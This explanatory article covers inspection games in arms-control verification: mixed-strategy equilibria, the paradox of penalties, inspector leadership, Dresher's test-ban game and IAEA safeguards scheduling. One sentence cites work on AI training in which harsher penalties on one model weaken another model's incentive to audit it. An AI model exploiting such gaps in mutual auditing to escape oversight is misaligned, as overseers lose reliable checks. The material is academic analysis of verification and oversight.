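# Inspection games: the game theory of arms-control verification

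## What is an inspection game, and why does the inspector choose at random?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspectee, who must obey a rule but may gain by breaking it, and an inspector, who checks for compliance but lacks the resources to check everywhere or all the time. It is a game in the technical sense because each party chooses while expecting the other to think ahead. The rule often comes from an arms-control treaty, but *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) also lists tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security as applications.

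The two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites. The inspectee likes an undetected violation best, then compliance, and a detected violation least. The inspector likes compliance best, preferably without the cost of an inspection, and an undetected violation least. The inspector ranks a detected violation in between, because the inspection caught the cheating but did not prevent it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, therefore name deterrence as the inspector's main objective and the risk of early detection as the means.

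For Avenhaus and Krieger, the inspector in an inspection game tries to stop someone from planning and carrying out an illegal act. They therefore exclude quality control and search problems from the field. A factory that samples its products for defects also inspects with limited resources, but no adversary decides where the defects will appear. A submarine hiding from a destroyer is a thinking adversary, but it breaks no rule by hiding.

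Officials and political scientists have often objected that the models treat a state as a potential cheater even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, replies that the analysis needs this assumption. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. To show that compliance is part of an equilibrium, the analyst has to work out what the state would get by violating the treaty.

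The field grew out of the Cold War, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s. In 1962 Melvin Dresher analysed how to spread a few inspections over a larger number of occasions. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the arms-control work into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers studied a ban on nuclear tests and paid more attention to strategy than to measurement error. From 1968 to about 1985, they focused on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Its verification relies on material accountancy, which compares recorded with measured amounts of nuclear material, so the models had to include statistical decision theory. After 1985, researchers turned to how the political and technical sides of verification fit together, prompted by agreements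 on intermediate-range nuclear forces, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and by perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

### A two-by-two game

The smallest useful example has one site and one occasion. The inspector either inspects or stays away, and the inspectee either complies or violates. Both choose at the same time, and an inspection always detects a violation. In each cell below, the inspector's payoff is on the left and the inspectee's is on the right.

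| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −12 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The inspector loses 1 if it inspects a compliant inspectee, 10 if it misses a violation, and 6 if it catches one. The inspectee gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 12 from a detected one.

No cell of the table is stable, because in each one a player would do better by switching actions. If the inspector is sure to inspect, the inspectee complies, since 0 is better than −12. But if the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector prefers not to inspect and saves the cost of 1. The inspectee then violates and gains 4. The inspector responds to a sure violation by inspecting, since −6 is better than −10, and the cycle repeats.

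The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses among its actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of an inspection. Compliance gives the inspectee 0. A violation gives it −12 with probability p and 4 with probability 1 − p, an average of 4 − 16p. In equilibrium, p must be 1/4, where the two payoffs are equal and the inspectee has no reason to prefer either action. If p were higher, the inspectee would always comply, and the inspector would then stop inspecting. If p were lower, the inspectee would always violate, and the inspector would then always inspect.

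The same reasoning determines q, the probability of a violation. Inspecting gives the inspector −1 with probability 1 − q and −6 with probability q, an average of −1 − 5q. Not inspecting gives an average of −10q. These are equal when 5q = 1, so q = 1/5.

When both players choose independently at these rates, the inspectee complies without being inspected on 60 per cent of occasions and is inspected and found compliant on 20 per cent. It violates without being caught on 15 per cent and is caught violating on 5 per cent. The inspector's average payoff is −2, and the inspectee's is 0, the same as it would get by always complying.

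The equilibrium inspection probability depends only on the ratio of the inspectee's two payoffs. This ratio, called the penalty factor b, is the inspectee's loss when caught divided by the gain from an undetected violation. Here b = 12/4 = 3, so the inspection probability is 1/(1 + b) = 1/4.

Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, which Avenhaus modelled as a game, offers a rough check on this kind of calculation. In equilibrium, the probability of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so fare dodgers pay on average as much as honest passengers. The actual Munich figures came close to this. The model also implies that fines just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes the gap partly to passengers recognising the inspectors before a check could begin, which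 meant the checks were not random for the people most likely to travel without a ticket. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel.

### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the treaty parties double the penalty, so a caught inspectee loses 24 instead of 12. A violation now gives the inspectee an average of 4 − 28p, which is zero at p = 1/7. The probability of inspection therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/7. The probability of a violation remains 1/5, because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed.

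At the old inspection rate of 1/4, the doubled penalty means that a violation loses the inspectee 3 on average, so the inspectee stops violating. The inspector is then paying for inspections that find nothing, so it cuts them back. It can keep cutting until the rate reaches 1/7, where violating and complying again have the same average payoff. The players' average payoffs remain −2 for the inspector and 0 for the inspectee. Uncaught violations rise slightly, from 15 to about 17 per cent of occasions, because the inspector checks less often.

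Violations do respond to the inspector's costs. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, whether or not it found anything, the equilibrium probability of a violation would fall from 1/5 to 1/10 and the inspector's average loss from 2 to 1. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for this pattern, in which a change in one player's incentives alters only the other player's behaviour.

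The paradox depends on who receives the penalty. In the Munich model, the transport authority keeps the fines, and the equilibrium share of fare dodgers is the cost of a check divided by the fine. A higher fine reduces both dodging and checks, because the authority gains more from each dodger it catches. Treaty sanctions seldom bring the inspector income.

George Tsebelis brought the argument into the study of crime in 1989. He was challenging the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against a fixed chance of punishment. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the chance of being caught as a fact of nature when an opponent chooses it. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggested that the strategic argument could explain why many field studies had failed to find less crime where punishments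 were higher. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe a similar trade-off in AI training, where stronger penalties for one model weaken a second model's incentive to audit it.

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction in a laboratory with 196 subjects in Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a knowledge quiz, then each played as either an inspectee or an inspector for 30 rounds. In each round the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. An inspectee could steal from the other inspectee, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could spend 5 points to uncover that person's decision, earning 10 points for exposing a theft. An exposed thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds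 and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so that the order of the penalties could not explain the result.

With these payoffs, the predicted theft rate is 50 per cent under both penalties, and the predicted inspection rate falls from 83 to 20 per cent. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

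| | Theft, low penalty | Theft, high penalty | Inspection, low penalty | Inspection, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| **Low penalty first** | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| **High penalty first** | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

When the penalty rose, inspectors cut back, but by far less than the theory predicts. Theft fell too, which the theory rules out. Over the 5,880 decisions, the penalty affected theft more than it affected inspection. Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose decisions mixed calculation with random noise, and the simulation matched the data best when noise made up about half of the decision. In their interpretation, harsher punishment works because people do not reason all the way to the equilibrium. This is weak reassurance for arms control, because a government with a professional staff may reason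 further than a laboratory subject playing for a few euros, and the closer it comes to the equilibrium, the less a harsher penalty would deter it.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found in an experiment that fines reduce non-compliance. But standard theory already predicts this in their version of the game, so the result is weaker evidence against the paradox than the Leipzig data.

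Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, drop the assumption of rational players and study two populations, citizens and inspectors, whose members copy peers with higher payoffs. In infinitely large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and the average crime rate over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate whatever the penalty. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group, and it can't return because nobody is left to copy it from. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting. Very high penalties almost always ended in the extinction of crime, because they bring the cycle so close to zero crime that a small random change can eliminate it. Penalties barely above the gain from crime almost always had the same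 result, but in those runs inspection first took over the whole inspector population and crime then died out. Crime was most likely to survive at penalties in between.

The size of the penalty stops mattering when inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, a limit the two physicists consider realistic. The outcome then depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is common enough to make inspection worthwhile, it dies out. If it is rarer than that, inspectors stop inspecting and crime takes over. Avoiding the paradox also requires many players on each side and a behaviour that never returns once it has vanished. A treaty usually has a single inspectorate and a modest number of states, and any government can still consider a violation that no state is currently committing.

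### Announcing the inspection probability

In the game so far, both players choose at the same time. Michael Maschler changed this in the 1960s by letting the inspector announce and commit to an inspection probability before the inspectee chooses. *Inspection games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes this inspector leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. Von Stengel explains that this is because an inspectee with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate, whereas an inspector can publish its plans without embarrassment.

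In the game with a penalty of 12, suppose the inspector commits to inspecting with probability 0.26. Violating gives the inspectee an average of −0.16 and complying gives it 0, so it complies. The inspector then loses only from the occasional inspection that finds nothing, an average of 0.26 instead of 2. Any probability above 1/4 is enough to secure compliance. In the formal solution, the inspectee complies even at exactly 1/4, where it is indifferent, because the inspector could always secure compliance by announcing a slightly higher probability. The inspector's average loss is then 0.25.

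The announcement improves the inspector's payoff by changing the inspectee's behaviour, while the inspection rate stays almost the same as before. At a rate of 1/4, the inspector's average payoff is −0.25 if the inspectee complies and −9 if it violates. When the two choose simultaneously, the inspectee violates one time in five, so the inspector's average payoff is −2. With the announcement, the inspectee always complies, and the inspector's payoff rises to about −0.25. A binding promise to inspect every time would also ensure compliance, but the inspector's payoff would be −1, so randomising cuts the loss by about three quarters.

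Under leadership, harsher penalties also become useful to the inspector again, because they achieve the same compliance with fewer inspections. With the doubled penalty, committing to inspect with probability 1/7 is enough, and the inspector's loss falls to about 0.14.

The inspector needs a fair idea of the inspectee's payoffs, and announcing too low an inspection probability can lead to a much larger loss than announcing one that is too high. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 5 to the inspectee, not 4. The threshold is then 5/17, or about 0.29, so announcing 0.26 leads to a certain violation and an average loss of almost 9 for the inspector. Announcing 0.35 would have kept the inspectee compliant, with a loss of 0.35. An inspector unsure of the threshold should therefore err on the high side.

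The announcement works only if the inspectee believes that the inspector is committed to it. Once compliance is assured, each inspection adds 1 to the inspector's loss and finds nothing, so the inspector would rather skip it. An inspectee that foresees this will ignore the announcement, which returns the players to the simultaneous game with its loss of 2. The inspectee also cannot easily tell whether the inspector has kept its word. An inspector that keeps to the announced probability of 1/4 still skips three occasions out of four on average, so one occasion without an inspection reveals very little, although ten in a row would have a chance of only about 6 per cent.

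*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector tells the inspectee its safeguards procedures in advance. Maschler's version used a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. The device can show that the draw was fair, but the inspector must still carry out any inspection the draw selects, even though the inspector expects to find nothing.

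## How should a limited number of inspections be spread over time?

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers register many underground events that could be either earthquakes or explosions, and the Americans held that only visits to the sites could settle the doubtful cases. According to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year after the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 April 1963 the Americans and the British asked for seven. They had earlier asked for about twenty, as President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan reminded Khrushchev in a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department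 of State to the Embassy* (1963). The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev often maintained that more than three would amount to spying, and that in July 1963 he refused inspections altogether. The treaty they signed in August left underground tests legal.

Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) had already modeled this kind of problem as a game. In his game, an inspector may examine a fixed number of events from a longer series, such as seismic events under a test ban. The violator can count the inspections and so always knows how many are left.

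Suppose there are 20 suspicious events in a year, and a violator who is caught has to stop but suffers no further penalty. The inspector's best plan is then to choose the inspection dates at random, with every set of dates equally likely. With n events and m inspections, a single illegal test is inspected with probability m/n, which is 15 per cent for three inspections and 35 per cent for seven.

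Better seismology can substitute for more inspections. In 1965 the Agency told other departments that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. In the example, three inspections give a 35 per cent chance of detection if the number of unexplained events falls from 20 to between eight and nine. The Agency also cited an estimate that a feasible seismic network would leave about nine unidentified events above magnitude 4.5 in an average year.

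The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a few inspections would make little difference, because a small clandestine test would be "undetected and unknown" and nobody would have a reason to request an inspection. Dresher's model assumes that any violation is on the list of events from which the inspector draws, so the probability m/n does not apply to a test that goes undetected.

### Solving the game backwards

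Equal chances are no longer the best plan when a detected violator faces a penalty beyond having to stop. The full game has n occasions and m inspections, and both players know both numbers. On each occasion, the inspector decides whether to inspect while the inspectee decides whether to violate. The inspectee wants to violate at most once. An inspection always detects a violation on the same occasion but never reveals an earlier one. For the inspectee, an undetected violation is worth 1 and a detected one is worth −b, where b is the penalty factor. Dresher set b at 1 and treated the game as zero-sum, meaning one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

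Let v(n, m) be the inspector's average payoff when both sides play as well as they can. If there are at least as many inspections as occasions, the inspector can cover them all, so the inspectee complies and the payoff is 0. If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates safely and the payoff is −1. In every other case, the first occasion is a two-by-two game, shown here with the inspector's payoffs.

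| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| **Inspector stays away** | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

A violation ends the game at once, whether or not it is caught. If the inspectee complies, the players move on to a game with one occasion fewer, and with one inspection fewer if the inspector has just used one. The entries in the left column are therefore the values of shorter games. One can solve a game of any length by starting with the shortest games and working up, solving a two-by-two table like those in the previous section at each step. This saves a great deal of work, because seven inspections can be spread over 20 occasions in 77,520 ways, but there are fewer than 200 combinations of occasions left and inspections left.

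Von Stengel gives the solution as a formula. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n, and define

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·bᵐ + C(n, 1)·bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

For a single intended violation, the value of the game and the probability p of an inspection on the first occasion are

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

The function s follows the addition rule of Pascal's triangle, s(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1) + s(n − 1, m). The inspector inspects with probability p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m) and stays away with probability s(n − 1, m)/s(n, m). When b is 0, only the last term of s is nonzero and p reduces to m/n, as in the test-ban example.

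### Three occasions and one visit

If n = 3, m = 1 and b = 1, then s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and s(2, 0) = 1, so the inspector visits on the first occasion with probability 1/4. With two occasions left, s(2, 1) = 1 + 2 = 3, so an inspector that has not yet used its visit does so on the second occasion with probability 1/3. If it still has the visit on the third occasion, it uses it with certainty.

| Occasion | Chance of a visit if the visit is still unused | Overall chance of a visit |
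|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Second** | 1/3 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| **Third** | 1 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |

The value is −C(2, 1)/4 = −1/2, so the inspectee gains 1/2 on average. A violation on the first occasion succeeds three times out of four, for an average gain of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Planning to violate on the second occasion carries the same 1/4 chance of meeting the inspector, so the average gain is the same. Violating on the third occasion regardless of what has happened before would gain only 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The inspectee can instead wait until the visit has taken place and violate on the next occasion, or comply throughout if the visit is left until the third. The visit comes on the first or second occasion half the time, so waiting also gains 1/2 on average.

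In equilibrium the inspectee also randomizes. It violates on the first occasion with probability 1/4 and, if neither a violation nor a visit has happened by then, on the second with probability 1/3. If the visit takes place before it has violated, it is certain to violate afterwards. Overall, the inspectee violates without being caught with probability 5/8, is caught with probability 1/8, and complies throughout with probability 1/4.

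With a single visit, the inspector gives the first n − 1 occasions equal probability and the last one 1 + b times as much, where b is the penalty. With three occasions and b = 1, the third is therefore twice as likely to be inspected as each of the others. A heavier penalty makes a visit on the last occasion more likely, because a small chance of a visit is then enough to make an early violation unattractive, and an early visit leaves every later occasion unguarded.

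Avenhaus and Krieger compare this game with one in which neither side observes the other. In the example, an inspectee that cannot see the visits gains 1/3 on average, which is 1/6 less than one that can. The inspectee that sees the visits does better because it can back out when the visit is still to come. This advantage disappears when b is 0, because an inspectee that faces no penalty has no reason to back out.

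### Violations the inspector never saw

An inspectee may want to violate more than once. In von Stengel's example, a country needs several thefts of nuclear material for a bomb, and the last theft, which completes the bomb, may be worth the most. This complicates the recursion. To move from one table to the next, the players have to know how many violations have already succeeded, and an inspector who stayed away cannot know this.

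If the inspectee intends only one violation, the inspector doesn't need to know whether it has already succeeded. If it has, nothing the inspector does will change the outcome, so the inspector can act as if the violation were still to come. Von Stengel proved in 2016 that the inspector doesn't need this information in a much wider class of games either. In these games, the inspectee may plan any number k of violations, each with its own reward. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the inspectee keeps the rewards of its earlier successes. The formula for p is the same as above. It depends on the number of occasions and inspections left and on the penalty factor, but not on k or the rewards.

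In the three-occasion example, suppose the inspectee plans two violations, each worth 1. The inspector's average loss rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of a violation on the first occasion rises from 1/4 to 5/12. The inspector still visits on the first occasion with probability 1/4 and, if it doesn't, on the second with probability 1/3. It therefore doesn't need to estimate how many violations the inspectee plans, or revise its schedule for violations it may have missed. Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, one violation and as many as possible, but did not work out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel thinks he would otherwise have noticed that they are the same in both. No simple intuition for the result is known, and von Stengel regards the algebraic proof as the best explanation at present.

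The result depends on the strong condition that the penalty for each violation is the same multiple b of what the violator would have gained from it. Von Stengel also proved the converse, that under any other penalty rule the inspector's best schedule depends on how many violations remain. With two occasions and one visit left, the inspector should visit on the first occasion with probability 1/(2 + b). Suppose an ordinary theft is worth 1, the final one is worth 3, and the penalty is 1 for either. Then b is 1 for an ordinary theft and 1/3 for the final one, so the inspector would have to know which theft comes next to choose the right probability, which is 1/3 for an ordinary theft and 3/7 for the final one.

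Real sanctions are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. A rule that makes a violator hand back everything it has gained so far breaks it, because the penalty grows with the number of past successes. Von Stengel defends proportional penalties by arguing that the inspectee, at least, knows what is at stake each time. For a treaty, the theorem is most useful where the violations are similar and each carries the same sanction.

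### When the visits run out

The zero-sum game leaves out the inspector's preference for compliance over a detected violation. Adding it does not change the inspector's schedule, which depends only on the inspectee's payoffs, but it makes a binding announcement valuable, as it did on a single occasion. Maschler worked out the announcement for a whole sequence of occasions in 1966, and von Stengel extended it to several violations. On each occasion the inspector uses Maschler's roulette wheel to decide whether to visit, with the same probabilities p as before. The inspectee complies while any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates on every remaining occasion until it has carried out all the violations it wants.

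In the three-occasion example, suppose that a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. The inspector's average loss is 0.8 without the announcement and 0.5 with it, because the inspectee then violates only after a visit on the first or second occasion, which happens half the time. The inspectee's average gain is 1/2 either way.

Inspector leadership secures complete compliance on a single occasion, but over a sequence with a fixed number of inspections it secures compliance only until the last one. Because violations come only after the last inspection, the inspector never catches one, and a record of clean inspections is no evidence that the inspectee has kept the rule.

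Avenhaus and Krieger reject an argument that they say practitioners sometimes make against fixed quotas, that the inspectee can wait for the last visit and then violate. They point out that waiting is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games they study. The inspector in these games makes no binding commitments, so if it expected the inspectee to wait, it would hold its last visit back until the final occasion, leaving the inspectee no chance to violate afterwards. Under leadership the inspector has given up this reply, so waiting becomes the inspectee's equilibrium strategy. The practitioners' worry is thus justified only where the inspector has bound itself to a published schedule.

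The formula also gives the probability of an illegal test under the test-ban quotas. Under leadership, with one intended test and 20 suspicious events, it equals the probability that the inspector runs out of visits before the last event.

| Penalty factor b | Illegal test, three visits | Illegal test, seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 85% | 65% |
| **1** | 72% | 37% |
| **3** | 51% | 8% |

Increasing the number of visits from three to seven reduces the probability of a test by less than a quarter if there is no penalty, and by more than four fifths if the penalty is three times the gain. On these assumptions, the difference between three and seven visits mattered most if a Soviet leader expected a severe penalty for being caught. The negotiators' argument over numbers was therefore partly about what would happen after a detection.

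Kennedy and Macmillan's letter also raised an idea from the neutral countries at the Geneva talks, a quota covering several years instead of one. The recursion shows that this could help the inspector. Take two years with two suspicious events in each, one intended test and b = 1. Under leadership, the probability of a test is 1/2 with one visit per year, but falls to 3/11, or about 27 per cent, if the inspector can use the two visits at any time over the two years. The pooled quota does better because an annual quota leaves a year's second event unguarded once the inspector has visited the first, and does not let the inspector carry an unused visit into the next year.

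### Fixing only the average number

A treaty could avoid the problem of the last visit by fixing the average number of inspections and leaving the actual number to chance. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty might specify an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomising device to apply it. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares such a model with one in which the number of inspections is fixed. In both models, the inspectee must violate exactly once, and it gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it.

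The average-number model has no advantage in that setting. If every inspection detects the violation it meets, the inspectee's average gain is 1 − 2m/n in both models, where m is the fixed or average number of visits and n is the number of events. For three visits and 20 events, the gain is 0.7. In their 2020 book, the two researchers proved this result for three occasions, and for games of any length in which the inspectee ignores the history of visits. They conjecture that it holds generally. The unpredictability that some inspectors cite in favour of a random number brings no benefit in this model, and in some years the inspector must pay for more visits than it planned.

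However, these payoffs assume that the inspectee must violate, so they leave out deterrence, the main reason for fixing only the average number of inspections. Suppose instead that the inspectee may comply, and that the inspector visits each event with the same probability m/n, independently of earlier visits. Each event is then a copy of the single-occasion game, and the inspectee does best to comply if m/n is above 1/(1 + b). With 20 events, an average of three visits deters a violation if b is more than about 5.7, and an average of seven does so if b is more than about 1.9. Deterrence is as strong at the last event as at the first, however many visits have already taken place. In Dresher's game, by contrast, the inspectee violates with positive probability however large the penalty.

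The 2018 presentation states that a fixed number of inspections has no deterrent effect, but the 2020 book qualifies this. If the inspectee has to decide at the outset whether to comply for the whole period, a fixed number deters it under the same condition as an average. But a government that decides in January to comply can reconsider in October, once it knows that no inspections remain. Unless something holds it to its first decision, Dresher's version is the better guide.

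Fixing only the average number of inspections leaves each year's cost and intrusion uncertain. With independent draws at 15 per cent, the inspector makes more than three visits in about 35 per cent of years, six or more in about 7 per cent, and none in about 4 per cent. An inspectorate has to keep staff and money ready for the busy years. Avenhaus and Krieger note that practitioners have only been interested in fixed numbers, and that an inspector can limit the variation by choosing at random between the two whole numbers nearest to the average. This brings back part of the original problem, because an inspectee that has counted up to the higher number knows that no more visits will come. The inspected side may also want a firm upper limit. Khrushchev regarded a fourth visit as espionage, so he is unlikely to have accepted an average of three.

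## What have inspection games contributed to nuclear safeguards?

The most developed application of inspection games is in verifying the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under the treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages only two or three checks a year per location, so their timing matters.

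The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 gives the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The agency's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary plant, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

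| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium metal** | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| **High enriched uranium oxide** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| **Plutonium in spent reactor fuel** | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| **Low enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter of 30 July that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of high enriched uranium within one month. Such figures influence how often inspectors need to visit.

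Avenhaus and Krieger derive two kinds of model from the 1972 objective. "Early detection" leads to games in which the inspector tries to minimise the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. In games based on "timely detection", the inspector wins if it finds the violation within a critical time, such as the conversion time, and loses if it is even slightly late. Dresher's test-ban game is of the second kind, because an inspection catches a violation only if both happen on the same occasion.

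### One inspection, three possible dates

In the smallest interesting timing game, a full inventory check at the end of each year finds any violation. The inspector can also make one interim inspection, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspectee starts one violation, either at the beginning of the year or just after one of those three dates. An inspection finds a violation already under way, but one that starts just after the inspectors leave goes unnoticed until the next check. Both sides choose their dates in advance, and the inspectee wants the violation to last as long as possible.

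Starting a violation after the third date is never worthwhile, because the full check always detects it one quarter later. Tossing a coin to choose between starting after the first date and starting after the second would give the inspectee an average of at least one and a half quarters before detection. Three starting times remain, with these detection times in quarters.

| Violation starts | Inspection on date 1 | Inspection on date 2 | Inspection on date 3 |
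|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start of the year** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Just after date 1** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Just after date 2** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of inspecting on the three dates. As in the two-by-two game, the inspector's best probabilities make the inspectee's averages equal:

q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ = 3q₁ + q₂ + 2q₃ = 2q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃.

Setting the first average equal to the second gives q₂ + q₃ = 2q₁, and since the probabilities sum to 1, q₁ = 1/3. Setting the first equal to the third gives q₁ = 2q₃, so q₃ = 1/6 and q₂ = 1/2. The expected detection time is 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. The inspectee can guarantee itself the same 11/6 by choosing among the three starting times with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

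A fixed inspection in the middle of the year would allow a violation to last two quarters, so randomising saves only half a month. Choosing the three dates with equal probability saves nothing, since an inspectee that starts at once still gets two quarters on average. Randomising saves more time when the inspector has more dates to choose from. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solved the game for any number of dates. With 100 dates, the expected detection time falls to 37 per cent of the year, compared with about half for a fixed mid-year visit. The inspector then never visits in roughly the last third of the year, because the full check will come soon enough.

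All of this assumes that the inspectee commits in advance. If it can wait until after the inspection to start, the expected detection time with three dates returns to two quarters, and a fixed mid-year visit is as good as any random schedule.

The best schedule changes if detection counts only when it comes within a critical time. If that time is one quarter, the inspector should choose each date with probability 1/3, which gives every violation started before the third date a one-in-three chance of timely detection. Under the schedule of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violation started just after the second date would have only a one-in-six chance. An inspectorate therefore has to decide which of the two objectives to pursue before it can choose its dates.

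### Sealed casks and missed violations

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the timing game to the stores of spent fuel next to European nuclear power stations. These stores hold 80 to 190 sealed casks, each with 19 fuel elements. A single element contains about 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity, so a state needs to break only one seal to get that much. Inspectors may visit every three months, and they make a full check at the end of the year.

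Inspectors who check only some of the seals may miss the broken one. If they check x of N seals at random and r are broken, the non-detection probability is

β = C(N − r, x) / C(N, x),

where C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i things from n. For one broken seal this is simply 1 − x/N, so checking 84 of 100 seals leaves a 16 per cent chance of a miss.

A missed violation continues until the next inspection or the full check. In the top left cell of the table, for example, the detection time of 1 becomes 1 + 3β, because with probability β the violation lasts all four quarters. The inspector responds by moving its visit to earlier dates. For one, two and three interim inspections a year, the expected detection times in quarters are

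one: 11/6 + β, for β up to 1/6

two: (4 + 6β + 5β² + 2β³) / (3 + 2β + β²), for β up to 1/2

three: 1 + β + β² + β³.

Suppose the inspectorate wants an expected detection time of no more than two quarters in a store with 100 casks, and each seal takes five minutes to check. Setting each formula equal to 2 gives the largest acceptable β, which determines how many seals the inspectorate must check.

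| Interim inspections a year | Largest β | Seals per inspection | Seals per year | Checking time per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 0.167 | 84 | 84 | 7 h |
| **Two** | 0.500 | 50 | 100 | 4 h 10 min |
| **Three** | 0.544 | 46 | 138 | 3 h 50 min |

If the inspectorate pays a fixed amount per trip and per seal, one large inspection is cheapest because it needs the fewest trips and seals. Paperwork and evaluation leave only two or three hours for checking seals in a one-day visit, enough for 24 to 36 seals, so no inspection in any of the three plans can be finished in one day. At three hours a day, one inspection takes three days, two take four days in total, and three take six. The single inspection therefore needs the least time on site, although Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that the cost of overnight stays could favour several smaller inspections. If the inspectors can only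 make one-day visits and check 36 seals each time, even three visits a year give an expected detection time of about seven months.

The two-quarter target is also longer than the conversion time. A state could turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon parts within one to three months, so detection after six months would often come too late. Even three perfect inspections a year would take a full quarter to find a violation that started just after the previous check. The calculation shows how to meet a chosen detection time with few inspections, but it doesn't determine what that time should be.

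### When does a state comply?

The timing game assumes that the inspectee will violate, which keeps the analysis to technical quantities such as dates and detection probabilities. To study deterrence, the analyst has to add what the inspectee gains and loses. Let g be its gain for each quarter that the violation lasts and L its loss when caught, which in this game always happens by the end of the year. If T is the expected detection time, a violation is worth gT − L on average. The inspectee complies if this is negative, so the condition for deterrence is

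T < L/g.

With one perfect interim inspection, the best schedule, which is random, deters a violation if L/g is above 11/6. At 1.9, this schedule deters a violation but a fixed mid-year visit does not. At 1.8, no schedule with a single inspection is enough, so the inspectorate must carry out more inspections or the treaty parties must set heavier sanctions. The threshold is higher if inspections can miss violations. In the spent-fuel example, all three plans deter only if the loss from being caught is greater than the gain from two quarters of undetected violation.

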